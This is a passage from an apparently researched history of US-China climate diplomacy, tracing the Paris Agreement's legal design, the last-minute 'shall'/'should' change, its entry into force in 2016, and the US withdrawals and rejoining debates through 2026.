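| Differentiation "in relevant elements of the agreement" | September 2015 | Articles 4, 9 and 13, each in its own way | Same approach, different words |
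| Finance from "other countries willing to do so" | September 2015 | Article 9.2 | Same idea |
| "mid-century strategies" for low-carbon economies | September 2015 | Article 4.19 | Same idea, without the date |

The two close matches are good evidence that the bilateral texts shaped the treaty. The last two rows are weaker evidence because others had put forward similar ideas. The Lima decision had already recognised "complementary support" from countries other than rich ones. Statements by France and China, by the G7, and by Brazil and Germany took up the idea of deep long-term cuts in carbon, according to IDDRI, a French policy institute.

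### What Paris obliges states to do

The Paris Agreement is a treaty under international law, but only some of its provisions create legal duties. *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* (Bodansky, 2016) distinguishes these from the rest mainly by their verbs. "Shall" generally creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" states an expectation.

Every country must prepare a national pledge, submit a new one every five years and explain it clearly enough for others to understand. It must also regularly report its emissions and the information needed to track its progress. But it has no duty to achieve its pledge. Article 4.2 requires only that countries "pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of their pledges.

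A country that promises to cut its emissions by 20% and cuts them by only 5% has not broken the Paris Agreement if it adopted policies aimed at the target and reported the shortfall. It does break the agreement if it stops reporting or never submits a second pledge.

The European Union wanted a stronger rule, but it knew that the United States, China and India would all reject a duty to "achieve" pledges, so it proposed a duty to "implement" them. A country whose pledge included closing ten coal plants would have had to close them, but it would not have been in breach if its emissions still exceeded its target. The United States thought this was still too close to a binding target. The EU gave way, but it worked with the United States to secure strong duties on reporting and on submitting new pledges.

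Bodansky read Article 4.2 as not obliging individual countries even to implement their pledges. The International Court of Justice took a stricter view in a July 2025 advisory opinion, finding that countries must pursue measures capable of achieving their pledges. Even under that view, countries must make a real effort but need not reach a given level of emissions.

The Europeans argued that a government takes a legal duty more seriously than a political promise, and that other governments judge it more harshly for breaking a legal duty. The Americans answered with Stern's argument that binding targets would reduce both participation and ambition. Bodansky, a former State Department climate official, found that research had not settled which effect was larger. He also pointed to the Helsinki Declaration of 1975, which had no legal force but influenced human rights in the Soviet bloc because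 governments met regularly to review whether they were honouring it.

The Americans also had a domestic reason for their position. Obama could join without asking Congress only if each duty in the agreement was procedural, restated one the Senate had accepted in the Climate Convention in 1992, or matched existing American law. This requirement applied to finance as well as emissions. Article 9.1 says that rich countries "shall" provide money to developing countries, but Obama could accept it because it describes this as a continuation of their duties under the Convention.

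In October 2015 the State Department told Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking an agreement with legally binding emissions targets. Leaving the targets non-binding also kept the Paris Agreement outside the Byrd-Hagel Resolution's condition on developing countries.

### "Shall" and "should" in Article 4.4

The French released what they called the final draft on Saturday 12 December, a day after the conference had been due to end. Under Article 4.4, developed countries "shall continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide absolute emission reduction targets", while developing countries "should" continue their own efforts. American officials found the "shall" on page 21 when they read the printed text.

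The draft would have obliged the United States at least to adopt an absolute target, and perhaps to meet it. Lederman (2015), in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord*, wrote that the American delegates apparently thought such a duty would need approval from two thirds of the Senate or from majorities in both houses of Congress. Republicans controlled both houses. The draft also combined binding duties for rich countries with recommendations for developing ones, a combination the Senate had opposed in 1997.

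John Kerry recalled saying, "We cannot do this and we will not do this." He told the French that Obama could not support the agreement unless the word changed. The French warned that reopening the text might collapse the whole deal, because India and others wanted changes too.

Friedman (2015), in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis*, described the rest of the afternoon. Kerry met Xie Zhenhua as well as the Indian environment minister and others, while Todd Stern went around trying to convince sceptical delegates that the Americans were not getting a special deal. In the hall, senior Chinese and Venezuelan negotiators conferred in one huddle, and Kerry, Xie, Stern and Fabius in another. Shortly after seven, a clerk read out a list of typographical corrections that included changing "shall" to "should". Fabius brought down the gavel at 7:26.

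Kerry and Stern said that every earlier draft had used a different word, and Bodansky, who attended the conference as an adviser to C2ES, also called "shall" a mistake. Other delegates doubted this. "Frankly speaking, nobody's buying that," said Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, the Democratic Republic of Congo's lead envoy (quoted in Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*). Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, said that "shall" had been his group's "super red line". In *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*, Raman and Chiew of Third World Network also reported disquiet about the last two hours.

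The drafting history favours the American position, since a word that first appeared in the final text was unlikely to be an agreed compromise. Nijar's anger shows that the word still mattered to some countries, and they could have blocked the correction because the conference worked by consensus. China, a member of Nijar's bloc, did not object. That probably made it harder for the others to hold out, though no public record shows what Xie said to them.

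### Did the two countries unlock Paris?

The two governments thought their work had been decisive, or nearly so. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) says their leadership "galvanized global action" and was "a major contributor" to the agreement. Both presidents wanted the credit, so the statement is weak evidence by itself.

In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, Milkoreit asks why governments accepted in 2015 much the same system of voluntary pledges that many had rejected in Copenhagen. She answers with the idea of a "k-group", the smallest group of countries that can provide enough of a shared benefit for each of them to gain from cooperating. No country emits enough for its own cuts to solve climate change, but by her figures China (25%), the United States (13%), the European Union (10%) and India (7%) together produced 55% of global emissions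 in 2015. She thinks such a group could have made the agreement effective, and that other countries would trust voluntary pledges only if the two largest emitters had clearly accepted the system.

The 55% figure is somewhat arbitrary. Milkoreit takes it from Kyoto's entry-into-force rule, which was not designed to measure how much cooperation makes a climate treaty worthwhile. But her main point does not depend on the figure, because few governments would have expected much from a treaty that left out a quarter of the world's emissions.

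C2ES's *The enduring power of US-China climate leadership* (2016) suggests that the announcement could also have helped by stopping each country from using the other's inaction as an excuse for not doing more, as both had done for years. This excuse had been available to smaller countries too, since their own cuts would achieve little if the two largest emitters did nothing.

The number of pledges seems to support this. More than 80 countries had made numerical pledges after Copenhagen, and 187 had filed one by the end of the Paris conference. Obama and Xi had said they hoped to "inject momentum" into the talks and inspire other countries to announce targets, preferably by March 2015 (IISD, 2014).

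However, the Warsaw conference had invited countries to make these pledges and set the March date a year before the announcement. The 1 October cut-off for the UN's summary also gave countries a reason to file by then, whatever the United States and China did. The European Union had set its target of at least 40% below 1990 levels by 2030 in October 2014, according to China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014), so the announcement cannot have caused that pledge. About 110 developing countries made their pledges at least partly conditional on financial support, which suggests that many cared more about money than about China's emissions peaking in 2030.

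Agreement between the two countries was also not enough to produce a treaty. The United States and China both backed the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, but the conference refused to adopt it. Governments later agreed in Durban to negotiate one agreement for all countries, and in Warsaw to base it on nationally determined pledges. So by November 2014, governments had already settled much of what Milkoreit sets out to explain, though American diplomats had pushed hard for it.

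The French also ran a much better conference than the Danes had. French leaders visited more than 140 countries beforehand, and on the last afternoon Fabius found a way to change the text without reopening negotiations on it. Milkoreit objects that a conference chair has to stay neutral between proposals, so good chairing can explain why governments reached agreement but not why they agreed on voluntary pledges. That is fair, but the claim that the United States and China made the Paris Agreement possible is also about why governments reached agreement, so French chairing is relevant to it.

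Other countries also shaped the content. The Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, started the High Ambition Coalition, which brought the European Union together with 79 African, Caribbean and Pacific states. It pressed for a 1.5°C limit on global warming. Obama and Xi's September statement mentioned only the goal of staying below 2°C, but in the Paris Agreement countries also promised to "pursue efforts" to stay within 1.5°C. AICGS's *Transatlantic Climate Diplomacy* describes an unplanned division of labour, in which the United States did most of the work of persuading China and some other emerging economies, while the European Union built its own coalitions.

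Cheaper clean energy may have mattered more than any of this diplomacy. Wind and solar costs had fallen quickly since Copenhagen, and Milkoreit notes that governments increasingly saw cutting emissions as an economic opportunity. Lower costs would have made pledges easier for every country, including the United States and China. They may therefore have helped cause both the joint announcement and the later pledges, in which case the announcement would deserve less credit for those pledges than the order of events suggests. But lower costs cannot explain why the Lima decision contained the Beijing wording.

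*Making the Paris agreement* (Allan, Roger and colleagues, 2023) separates background conditions from intermediate and immediate ones to avoid choosing a single cause. This approach suits the evidence. Cheaper energy changed what countries could afford, the decisions made from Durban to Warsaw determined the kind of treaty they were negotiating, and the bilateral statements helped them get past particular disputes in the final year.

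### What a counterfactual would need to show

Dialogue Earth's *Trump's victory may force climate leadership role onto China* says that the Paris Agreement needed "the shared commitment of the largest players in the room". That is very likely true of the United States and China, since either country could have blocked consensus or stayed out. People who make this claim often combine it with a second, that Paris needed the two countries' joint announcement, which doesn't follow. Each could have announced its own target separately in early 2015 and still supported the treaty.

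The right comparison is therefore with a world in which the secret talks failed in October 2014 but both governments kept the same interests and domestic policies. To show that the announcement was necessary, a historian would need evidence that the Lima talks would have broken down without the Beijing wording, and that nobody had an acceptable alternative. Drafts from the days before the compromise and accounts from negotiators outside the two delegations would help.

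Evidence from national pledges would have to come from inside governments. Cabinet papers showing that India or Brazil strengthened a planned pledge after 12 November would be much better evidence than the total of 187. Another important question is whether China would have accepted a single reporting system without the September statement. China still argued for separate rules for rich and developing countries in its formal pledge that summer, so the September wording looks like a real concession.

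Without the two statements, governments in Paris would probably still have agreed on national pledges, because they had chosen that system in 2013 and the United States and China both wanted it. They would have found it harder to replace the division between Annex I countries and the rest. China had defended that division for two decades, and few developing countries would have given it up before China did.

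## Joining together and bringing the Paris Agreement into force, 2016

When governments agreed in Durban to negotiate a new treaty, they planned for it to take effect in 2020, so after Paris most of them had no reason to hurry. Obama did, because his presidency would end in January 2017, and on 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan until the courts had ruled on challenges to it.

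Seven weeks later, on 31 March, Obama and Xi announced that both countries would sign the Paris Agreement on 22 April, the first day it opened for signature. They would then take their "respective domestic steps" to join "as early as possible this year", according to The White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2016). They urged other governments to do the same so that the agreement could enter into force early. AFP's *US, China to be among climate deal signatories* (2016) noted that Obama still faced a political and legal battle at home to meet his commitments.

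John Kerry signed the Paris Agreement for the United States on 22 April. More than 170 governments signed that day, a record for a UN treaty, and 15 of them also deposited their ratifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2016). By 10 August, 22 states had joined, but the Service estimated that they produced only 1.08% of global emissions.

### The deposit in Hangzhou

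Obama signed the American instrument of acceptance on 29 August, but he kept it for five days, so it did not yet commit the United States. The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement in Beijing on the morning of 3 September. At about 5:30 that afternoon, in Hangzhou, the two presidents handed their documents, one after the other, to the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon.

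This sequence meant that neither country had to go first. Both had finished their domestic procedures, and each gave its consent only when the other was present with its own document ready. The effect was much as if each had agreed to join only if the other did, although neither government had announced such a condition. No public record shows whether either would have joined alone that year.

The two presidents still had different priorities. In his speech, Xi called for "common but differentiated responsibility" and reminded developed countries of their promises of money and technology, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping, President Barack Obama of US and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2016). Obama emphasised timing, saying that by joining "ahead of schedule" the two countries had made it possible for the agreement to enter into force early too (The White House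 (2016)).

The two governments held their ceremony the day before China began hosting the G20 summit of large economies in Hangzhou. They chose the timing to put as much pressure as possible on the other members, according to Inside Climate News' *U.S. and China Ratify Paris Agreement, Upping Pressure on Other Nations* (2016).

### The arithmetic of Article 21

Under Article 21, the Paris Agreement would enter into force 30 days after at least 55 parties to the Climate Convention, accounting for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol set the same two thresholds but counted only Annex I emissions. Because Paris counted all parties' emissions, China had the largest share of any country.

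Negotiators also agreed in advance to calculate each country's share from the latest emissions figure it had reported by the day governments adopted the agreement. The official UNFCCC table therefore mixes years, using emissions from 2005 for China, 2000 for India and 2013 for the United States, and it carries a warning not to treat the total as an accurate estimate. It gives China 20.09% and the United States 17.89%, or 37.98% together. Milkoreit's figures for 2015 give China a larger share and the United States a smaller one, but they also add up to 38%.

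| Countries outside the agreement | Share that remains | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82.11% | Yes |
| China | 79.91% | Yes |
| United States and China | 62.02% | Yes |
| United States, China and India | 57.92% | Yes |
| United States, China and Russia | 54.49% | No |
| United States, China and the European Union | 49.94% | No |

Even together, the United States and China could not formally stop the agreement from entering into force. But if both had stayed out, countries with about 89% of the remaining emissions would have had to join (55 of the remaining 62.02 percentage points). Russia, with 7.53% of global emissions, could then have blocked the agreement alone, as it could have blocked Kyoto after the American exit.

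In practice, the agreement could not have entered into force in 2016 without them.

| Date in 2016 | Parties that had joined | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | 22 | 1.08% |
| 3 September, after the Hangzhou ceremony | 26 | 39.06% |
| 2 October, after India joined | 62 | About 52% |
| 5 October | 72 | More than 56% |

The ceremony cut the share of global emissions still needed to bring the agreement into force from 54% to 16%, which had to come from at least 29 more countries. Ban hoped they would join before his term ended in December (UN News' *In historic ceremony, UN chief hails China, US for formally joining Paris* (2016)). Without China and the United States, the countries that had joined by 5 October would have accounted for less than 20% of emissions.

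### How the others came in

A White House official expected 35 more countries to join by the end of the year, including Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea (Leggett 2016, *Paris Agreement*). That would have brought the total to almost 56% of global emissions, so the agreement could have been delayed if even one large country had not joined. Most commentators expected the European Union and Russia to join only in 2017.

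In a joint statement with the United States two days before the Hangzhou ceremony, India promised to work towards bringing the agreement into force "as soon as possible" but did not commit to joining that year. It joined on 2 October, Mahatma Gandhi's birthday. NDTV reported that this left the agreement slightly more than three percentage points short of the emissions threshold for entry into force.

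The European Union supplied the rest on 5 October, when it deposited its instrument together with those of Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia (Hungary's mission to the UN (2016)). It did not wait for its other 21 members. Under Article 21, the Union's instrument did not count in addition to those of its members, but the seven countries had 4.57% of global emissions in the official table, which was enough.

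The treaty's rules probably contributed to the Union's hurry. Under Article 16 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, only parties can take decisions at its meetings, and the first meeting would be held alongside the first annual climate conference after the agreement entered into force. The next conference was due that November. If other countries had crossed the threshold in time without the Europeans, the Union would have been only an observer at the first meeting of an agreement it had championed. This had not been a concern in August, when the total was 1%.

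Mogens Lykketoft, the president of the UN General Assembly, said the American and Chinese step put "useful pressure" on countries that had not yet joined. The timing fits, since 46 parties joined in the 32 days after the ceremony, compared with 24 others in the four and a half months before it. But Ban had also organised a special event on 21 September for countries to deposit their documents, and many had already promised to join. Donald Trump, the Republican candidate for president, had said he would block the agreement, which gave its supporters a reason to act before the November election. The joint deposit was a large part of the reason the agreement entered into force so early, but it might well have done so later without the deposit.

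Ban announced on 5 October that the conditions had been met. "What once seemed unthinkable, is now unstoppable," he said (United Nations' *Paris Climate Agreement to Enter into Force on 4 November, 2016* (2016)). The agreement entered into force on 4 November, four days before the American election. It took effect so early that governments had not yet written many of the procedures it relied on, including the detailed rules for reporting.

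### Joining without the Senate

Obama accepted the agreement without asking for the Senate's consent. His adviser Brian Deese told reporters on 29 August that the president would use authority "used in dozens of executive agreements in the past" (Washington Times, 2016).

In *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* (2016), David Wirth made the legal case by matching each duty in the Paris text to a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers. (He is a law professor and former State Department lawyer, not the Timothy Wirth who led the department's climate work in the 1990s.) The Climate Convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, already required the United States to report emissions and help fund developing countries. Presidents can also exchange information with foreign governments on their own authority, as one did in a 1980 agreement with Canada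 on acid rain. Obama could rely on the Clean Air Act for the duty to pursue measures at home. Each binding duty had at least one of these sources of support, and some had all three.

Bodansky (2015), in *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*, reached a similar but more guarded view seven months before the Paris text existed. He thought a president would be on "relatively firm legal ground" in joining without Congress's approval if the agreement was mainly procedural, elaborated the Convention and needed no new laws. In his view, binding emissions limits or new financial duties would weigh in favour of seeking that approval.

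Wirth went further and thought American negotiators had been too timid. He argued that Obama could have made the 2025 target binding, because existing law could plausibly deliver it. But the government's own estimates suggest that a president could probably not have met the target without Congress. The target was a cut in emissions of 26–28% from their 2005 level. At the end of 2015, the State Department estimated that the measures then in place, including the Clean Power Plan, would cut emissions by 12–16% by 2025, and that everything the administration thought it could do under existing law would bring the cut to 22–27%. The Supreme Court then suspended the Clean Power Plan, the largest of these measures.

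Opponents objected that the pledge was really domestic legislation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to climate regulation, argued in *Options for Addressing President Trump’s Paris Climate Pact Promise* that it mainly affected the American economy rather than relations with other countries. The institute asked why the Senate should have no role in a pact that promised new laws, regulations and foreign aid. Other critics said the agreement might lead over the decades to stronger duties than senators had expected when they approved the Convention.

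The objection is stronger politically than legally. A plan to change how a country produces its electricity affects more people than many of the treaties the Senate votes on. But the pledge gave Obama no new power. He still needed statutory authority for every regulation, and Congress still had to approve the money.

However, Obama's negotiators shaped the agreement to avoid a Senate vote that he would almost certainly have lost. That was evasion if senators are entitled to judge every important international commitment. But if their consent is needed only for obligations that a president cannot meet under existing law, Obama respected that limit by accepting a weaker agreement.

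In 2015, members of Congress introduced four resolutions stating that the agreement should go to the Senate, along with others that opposed it or set conditions. None advanced, although Republicans controlled both houses. The White House said little about its legal reasoning when the United States joined. When it later reported the agreement to Congress, it cited several sources of authority, including the Convention, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*. The law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, whose work appears in The ALI Adviser, want Congress to insist on more openness about the legal basis for such agreements.

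None of this gave China much reason to doubt that the United States was legally bound. Bodansky explained that an agreement binds a country internationally even if its president violated the constitution by joining, unless the violation was "manifest". He thought that exception would hardly ever apply, because the limits of the president's power are so uncertain.

The greater risk for other countries was that an agreement one president had joined without Congress's approval would be easier for a later president to leave without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017) concluded from past practice that a later president could do so. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) took the same view under Trump, stressing that Paris "was approved by the President alone". Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagreed in *Presidential Power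 to Terminate International Agreements*. He argued that Congress had known about and supported climate diplomacy for many years, and had thereby implicitly authorised presidents to make climate agreements but not to withdraw from them.

Senate consent might not have prevented an exit either. The Justice Department also argued that Congress cannot stop a president from ending a treaty the Senate has approved, and Bodansky noted that presidents can end such treaties in practice because the Supreme Court has declined to intervene. A two-thirds vote would have shown that both parties supported the agreement, which would have made leaving politically harder. In January 2026, lawyers were still debating whether a president could rejoin the Convention itself without new Senate consent, according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026).

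### Did Paris meet the Senate's conditions of 1997?

The Byrd-Hagel Resolution covered any later agreements under the Convention, including those not sent to the Senate, so it can be compared clause by clause with the Paris text.

| Clause of the resolution | What Paris contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applies if the agreement mandates new commitments to limit or reduce emissions for Annex I countries | A duty to make pledges and pursue measures, but no required level of emissions | Probably does not apply |
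| Must then mandate new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce emissions for developing countries | The same duty, with each country choosing its own target and date | Met in part |
| These must fall within the same compliance period | New pledges every five years, but first targets for 2025 (United States) and around 2030 (China) | Unclear |
| Must not seriously harm the US economy | No binding target | Probably met, but the pledge's cost was disputed |
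| If the Senate's consent is needed, must come with an account of the laws required and the costs | Obama did not seek consent | Did not arise |

Whether the Senate's condition on developing countries applied to Paris depends mostly on whether the agreement gave rich countries a new commitment to limit emissions. Since 1994, the Convention had required the United States to adopt policies that limited its emissions, so the duty in Article 4.2 to "pursue domestic mitigation measures" was arguably not new. The Congressional Research Service found that few experts thought Paris gave the United States any duties beyond those in the Convention. Most of the new duties fell on developing countries, which now had to accept common rules for reporting and review. On this reading, the Senate's condition did not apply.

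The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion weakens that reading. If a country must take measures capable of achieving its pledge, Article 4.2 looks more like a commitment to reduce emissions. Paris would then have to satisfy the rest of the Byrd-Hagel condition, which it does only in part. Article 4.2 applies equally to China, so the United States accepted no duty on emissions that China did not. But the agreement does not require China to adopt a particular limit by a particular date. Article 4.4 only encourages developing countries to move "over time" towards targets for their whole economies.

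Robert Byrd had said that China's first steps could be modest, so he might have accepted the size of its pledge, but he had also wanted the pledge to be binding. Trent Lott, who had wanted the same regulations at the same time, would have had no reason to be satisfied.

Byrd-Hagel's condition on economic harm is as hard to apply as it was in 1997, because the Senate never defined serious harm. A country can miss its Paris target without breaking the agreement, so the target cannot do much damage by itself, but regulations adopted to meet it could. The Competitive Enterprise Institute also feared that activists would use the pledge in lawsuits to force stricter rules. But the power plant rules came before the pledge, so it is hard to blame their cost on Paris.

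Under the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, an acceptable agreement could either bind both rich and developing countries to emissions limits or avoid new binding limits for rich countries. Obama took the second route, although Byrd had hoped for the first. Obama also avoided the resolution's last clause by not asking for the Senate's consent, so the Senate did not receive the account of laws and costs it had wanted since before Kyoto.

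### Article 28 and the next president

A party can give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement only after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. The United States could therefore give notice no earlier than 4 November 2019 and leave no earlier than 4 November 2020, the day after that year's presidential election. The earlier Climate Convention has the same rule, so negotiators had not written it with Trump in mind.

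Because governments brought the agreement into force in November 2016, the United States was already bound by it when the next president took office. If it had not yet been in force, the new president would have had no duties under it and could probably have taken back the American acceptance at once. The early start did not lengthen the wait before a country could leave. If the agreement had entered into force in March 2017, the earliest exit would have been in March 2021, after that presidential term had ended.

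Protecting the agreement from a successor was probably one of Obama's aims, but the public evidence does not show how much it mattered. Wirth wrote in August 2016 that the administration meant to "cement President Obama's climate legacy" by joining before the end of the year, and Trump's opposition was already public. In Hangzhou, Obama spoke only of leaving the next administration a relationship with China on a "strong and productive footing" (The White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2016)). He would have had reasons to hurry even if he had been certain that Hillary Clinton would win. An early start would bring forward the reporting duties and let him finish what he had begun with Xi while both were still in office.

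The protection was limited, because under Article 28.3 a country that leaves the Climate Convention also leaves the Paris Agreement. By 2017 the United States could leave the Convention on a year's notice, so a president willing to give up a treaty the Senate had approved could have left both by early 2018.

A president could also stay in the agreement and abandon the target. Wirth pointed out that Trump could do this without formally withdrawing, simply by announcing that "The United States changed its mind." Clinton would have been just as free to do so. Article 28 could keep the United States in the agreement for four years, during which it would still have to report and submit new pledges. If it neglected those duties, it would face only a committee that Article 15 requires to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

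## What happened when the United States left, 2017–2026

On 1 June 2017, less than seven months after the Paris Agreement entered into force, Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave it. His reasons resembled the two conditions in the Byrd-Hagel Resolution. According to the White House transcript, he said that China could "do whatever they want for 13 years", and that meeting the American target could eliminate up to 2.7 million jobs by 2025, a figure he took from a consultancy.

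Much of this complaint was about the countries' pledges, not the agreement. China's pledge did allow its emissions to rise until about 2030. But when Trump said the agreement let China build coal plants and stopped the United States from doing so, PolitiFact rated the claim false, because the text never mentions coal and forces neither country to act. Trump himself called the agreement "non-binding" and its burdens "draconian" in the same sentence. If the American target was too costly, he could have replaced it with a weaker one and stayed in the agreement.

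Trump offered to negotiate a return on fairer terms, but no such negotiation followed. He said the United States would stop carrying out the agreement that day, including its emissions pledge and its payments to the Green Climate Fund. In August 2017 his government wrote to the UN that it intended to withdraw as soon as it was eligible, according to World Nuclear News' *USA formally withdraws from Paris Agreement*. The letter had no legal effect because the three-year wait under Article 28 had not ended. That wait and the one-year notice period kept the United States in the agreement for more than three years after it abandoned its target.

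| Step | Announced | Formal notice or deposit | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit from Paris | 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return to Paris | 20 January 2021 | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second exit from Paris | 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Exit from the Climate Convention | 7 January 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

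Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the first withdrawal notice on the earliest possible day, according to the United Nations (2019). The exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Joe Biden won. On his first day in office, Biden accepted "every article and clause" of the agreement without asking Congress (Biden, *Acceptance on Behalf of the United States of America*, 2021). The UN received the document the same day, and membership resumed 30 days later, according to UN Climate Change's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021). The United States had been outside the agreement for 107 days.

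The second exit was much faster. Trump ordered it on the day he returned to office. The three-year waiting period had already passed, so only the year's notice remained. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) gives 27 January 2026 as the date it took effect. No other country has left the agreement (Schonhardt, *So long, Paris*, 2026).

### Why leaving the Convention matters more

Trump kept the United States in the Climate Convention during his first term, but on 7 January 2026 he ordered its withdrawal from the Convention and 65 other international bodies. The order defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, which left unclear whether the United States would formally leave the Convention. The United States settled this by giving formal notice on 27 February. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the withdrawal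 takes effect on 27 February 2027. The United States will be the first country to leave the Convention.

The exit will change little of what the government does day to day. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the annual climate conference, did not pay its share of the Convention's budget (usually about 22% of the core funds) and did not file a mandatory report on its emissions. It faced no penalty for any of this. Joanna Depledge, who studies the negotiations at Cambridge, told Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that the exit was symbolically huge but "in practice it makes little difference".

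Leaving the Convention matters mainly because it makes returning to the Paris Agreement harder. Under Article 20 of the Agreement, only parties to the Convention can join. Biden rejoined Paris by submitting one document and waiting 30 days. A president who takes office on 20 January 2029 would first have to rejoin the Convention, which takes 90 days, and then Paris, which takes another 30. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, think both steps could be completed within 120 days, by 20 May.

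That timetable holds only if the new president can rejoin the Convention without another Senate vote. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent, given without opposition, would still be enough. If it is not, rejoining would again need a two-thirds vote, which few observers expect a climate treaty to get.

In Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, and the law professor Jean Galbraith argue that the United States can rejoin the U.N. climate convention without another Senate vote, because the Senate's 1992 resolution approving it remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it. Nevitt and Patel add that nothing in the resolution's text limits the approval to one unbroken period of membership. Oona Hathaway of Yale cites the International Labour Organization and UNESCO as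 precedents. Presidents took the United States out of both, and later presidents rejoined without asking Congress again.

Those precedents are imperfect. When George W. Bush rejoined UNESCO, he relied on a 1946 statute, not a Senate resolution approving a treaty. Rademaker (2021), in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?*, argued against reusing consent when Biden's supporters hoped to return to that treaty, which covers surveillance flights. He thought the Senate had meant to authorise only one ratification. If its consent never expires, he argued, a president could revive the 1955 defence treaty with Taiwan, which Jimmy Carter ended in 1979, and commit the United States to a possible war with China on the basis of a 1950s vote. By the same logic, a president might reappoint a former defence secretary without a new confirmation vote.

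Galbraith's side replies that Congress implicitly cancelled the consent to the Taiwan treaty when it passed a new law on relations with the island. Congress has not done this with the Climate Convention, so rejoining it under the old consent is easier to defend. But Rademaker also objects that the president would decide whether an old consent still applies when Congress has not clearly cancelled it. The courts might refuse to hear a challenge to that decision.

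When Carter ended the Taiwan treaty, senators sued, but the Supreme Court declined to rule on whether he had the power to end it. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Michael Gerrard of Columbia University said judges might also avoid a case about rejoining. The courts' reluctance would probably help a president who wants to return, as it has helped presidents who wanted to leave. Depledge disagrees with most of the American lawyers. She thinks the Senate would have to vote again and sees "no way back now". In any case, other governments would know that a return based on a disputed legal theory could end with the next change of president.

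### Promises in Antalya

For the second year in a row, the United States sent no official delegation to the UN climate conference, COP31, which opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. More than 100 American governors, mayors and other state and city officials were due to attend, along with members of Congress, according to ABC News' *What to know about COP31* (2026).

Democrats, who had just made gains in the midterm elections, promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, said the results were a chance to start preparing for that return. She accepted that other countries had lost trust in the United States and expected a full return to leadership only under a Democratic president in 2029 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.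 Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*). Congress cannot itself deposit the documents needed to rejoin. A Democratic majority could try to protect climate spending, but Trump can veto its bills.

### What China did each time

China stayed in the Paris Agreement. In January 2017, days before Trump first took office, Xi Jinping told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should stick to the agreement. After Trump announced in June that the United States would withdraw, the Chinese government said it would keep its commitments.

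In September 2020, six weeks before the first American exit took effect, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China would aim for carbon neutrality before 2060. He also moved the date for peaking emissions from "around 2030" to before 2030. He asked for nothing from the United States in return. Xi may have timed the announcement to embarrass Trump or to please the European Union, which had been pressing China for a stronger target. Either way, the American exit did not lead China to weaken its pledge.

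Climate relations improved under Biden and his climate envoy, John Kerry, and the two governments issued a pair of joint statements in 2021. But in September of that year China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kerry that climate cooperation could not stay separate from the rest of the relationship. On 5 August 2022 China suspended the bilateral climate talks, along with several military and police contacts, because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan.

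Two days later the US Senate passed the largest climate spending bill in American history. China had withdrawn its cooperation over a matter unrelated to emissions, just as American climate policy was getting much stronger. It suspended only the talks and left its targets unchanged. Biden and Xi agreed in Bali that November to resume the talks.

In July 2023, while Kerry was in Beijing, Xi told a conference of officials that China was firmly committed to its targets, but that China alone would decide how and how fast to meet them.

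The two governments still reached another agreement. In the Sunnylands statement of November 2023, named after the estate where Obama and Xi had met ten years earlier, they revived a joint working group and supported efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. They also said their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had covered only carbon dioxide.

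China kept that last promise after the United States had given notice of its second exit. In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. Many outside analysts had wanted a cut of about 30%. The target also had the same weakness as the 2014 pledge, because Xi did not say how high the peak would be. A 10% cut would bring emissions to 90 if they peaked at an index value of 100, but only to 94.5 if they peaked at 105.

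None of these pledges depended on what the United States did. Xi came closest to setting a condition in the 2025 speech, when he said that meeting the new targets would require a supportive and open international environment. That was too vague to work as a condition, and it probably referred more to foreign tariffs on Chinese solar panels, batteries and electric cars than to American emissions.

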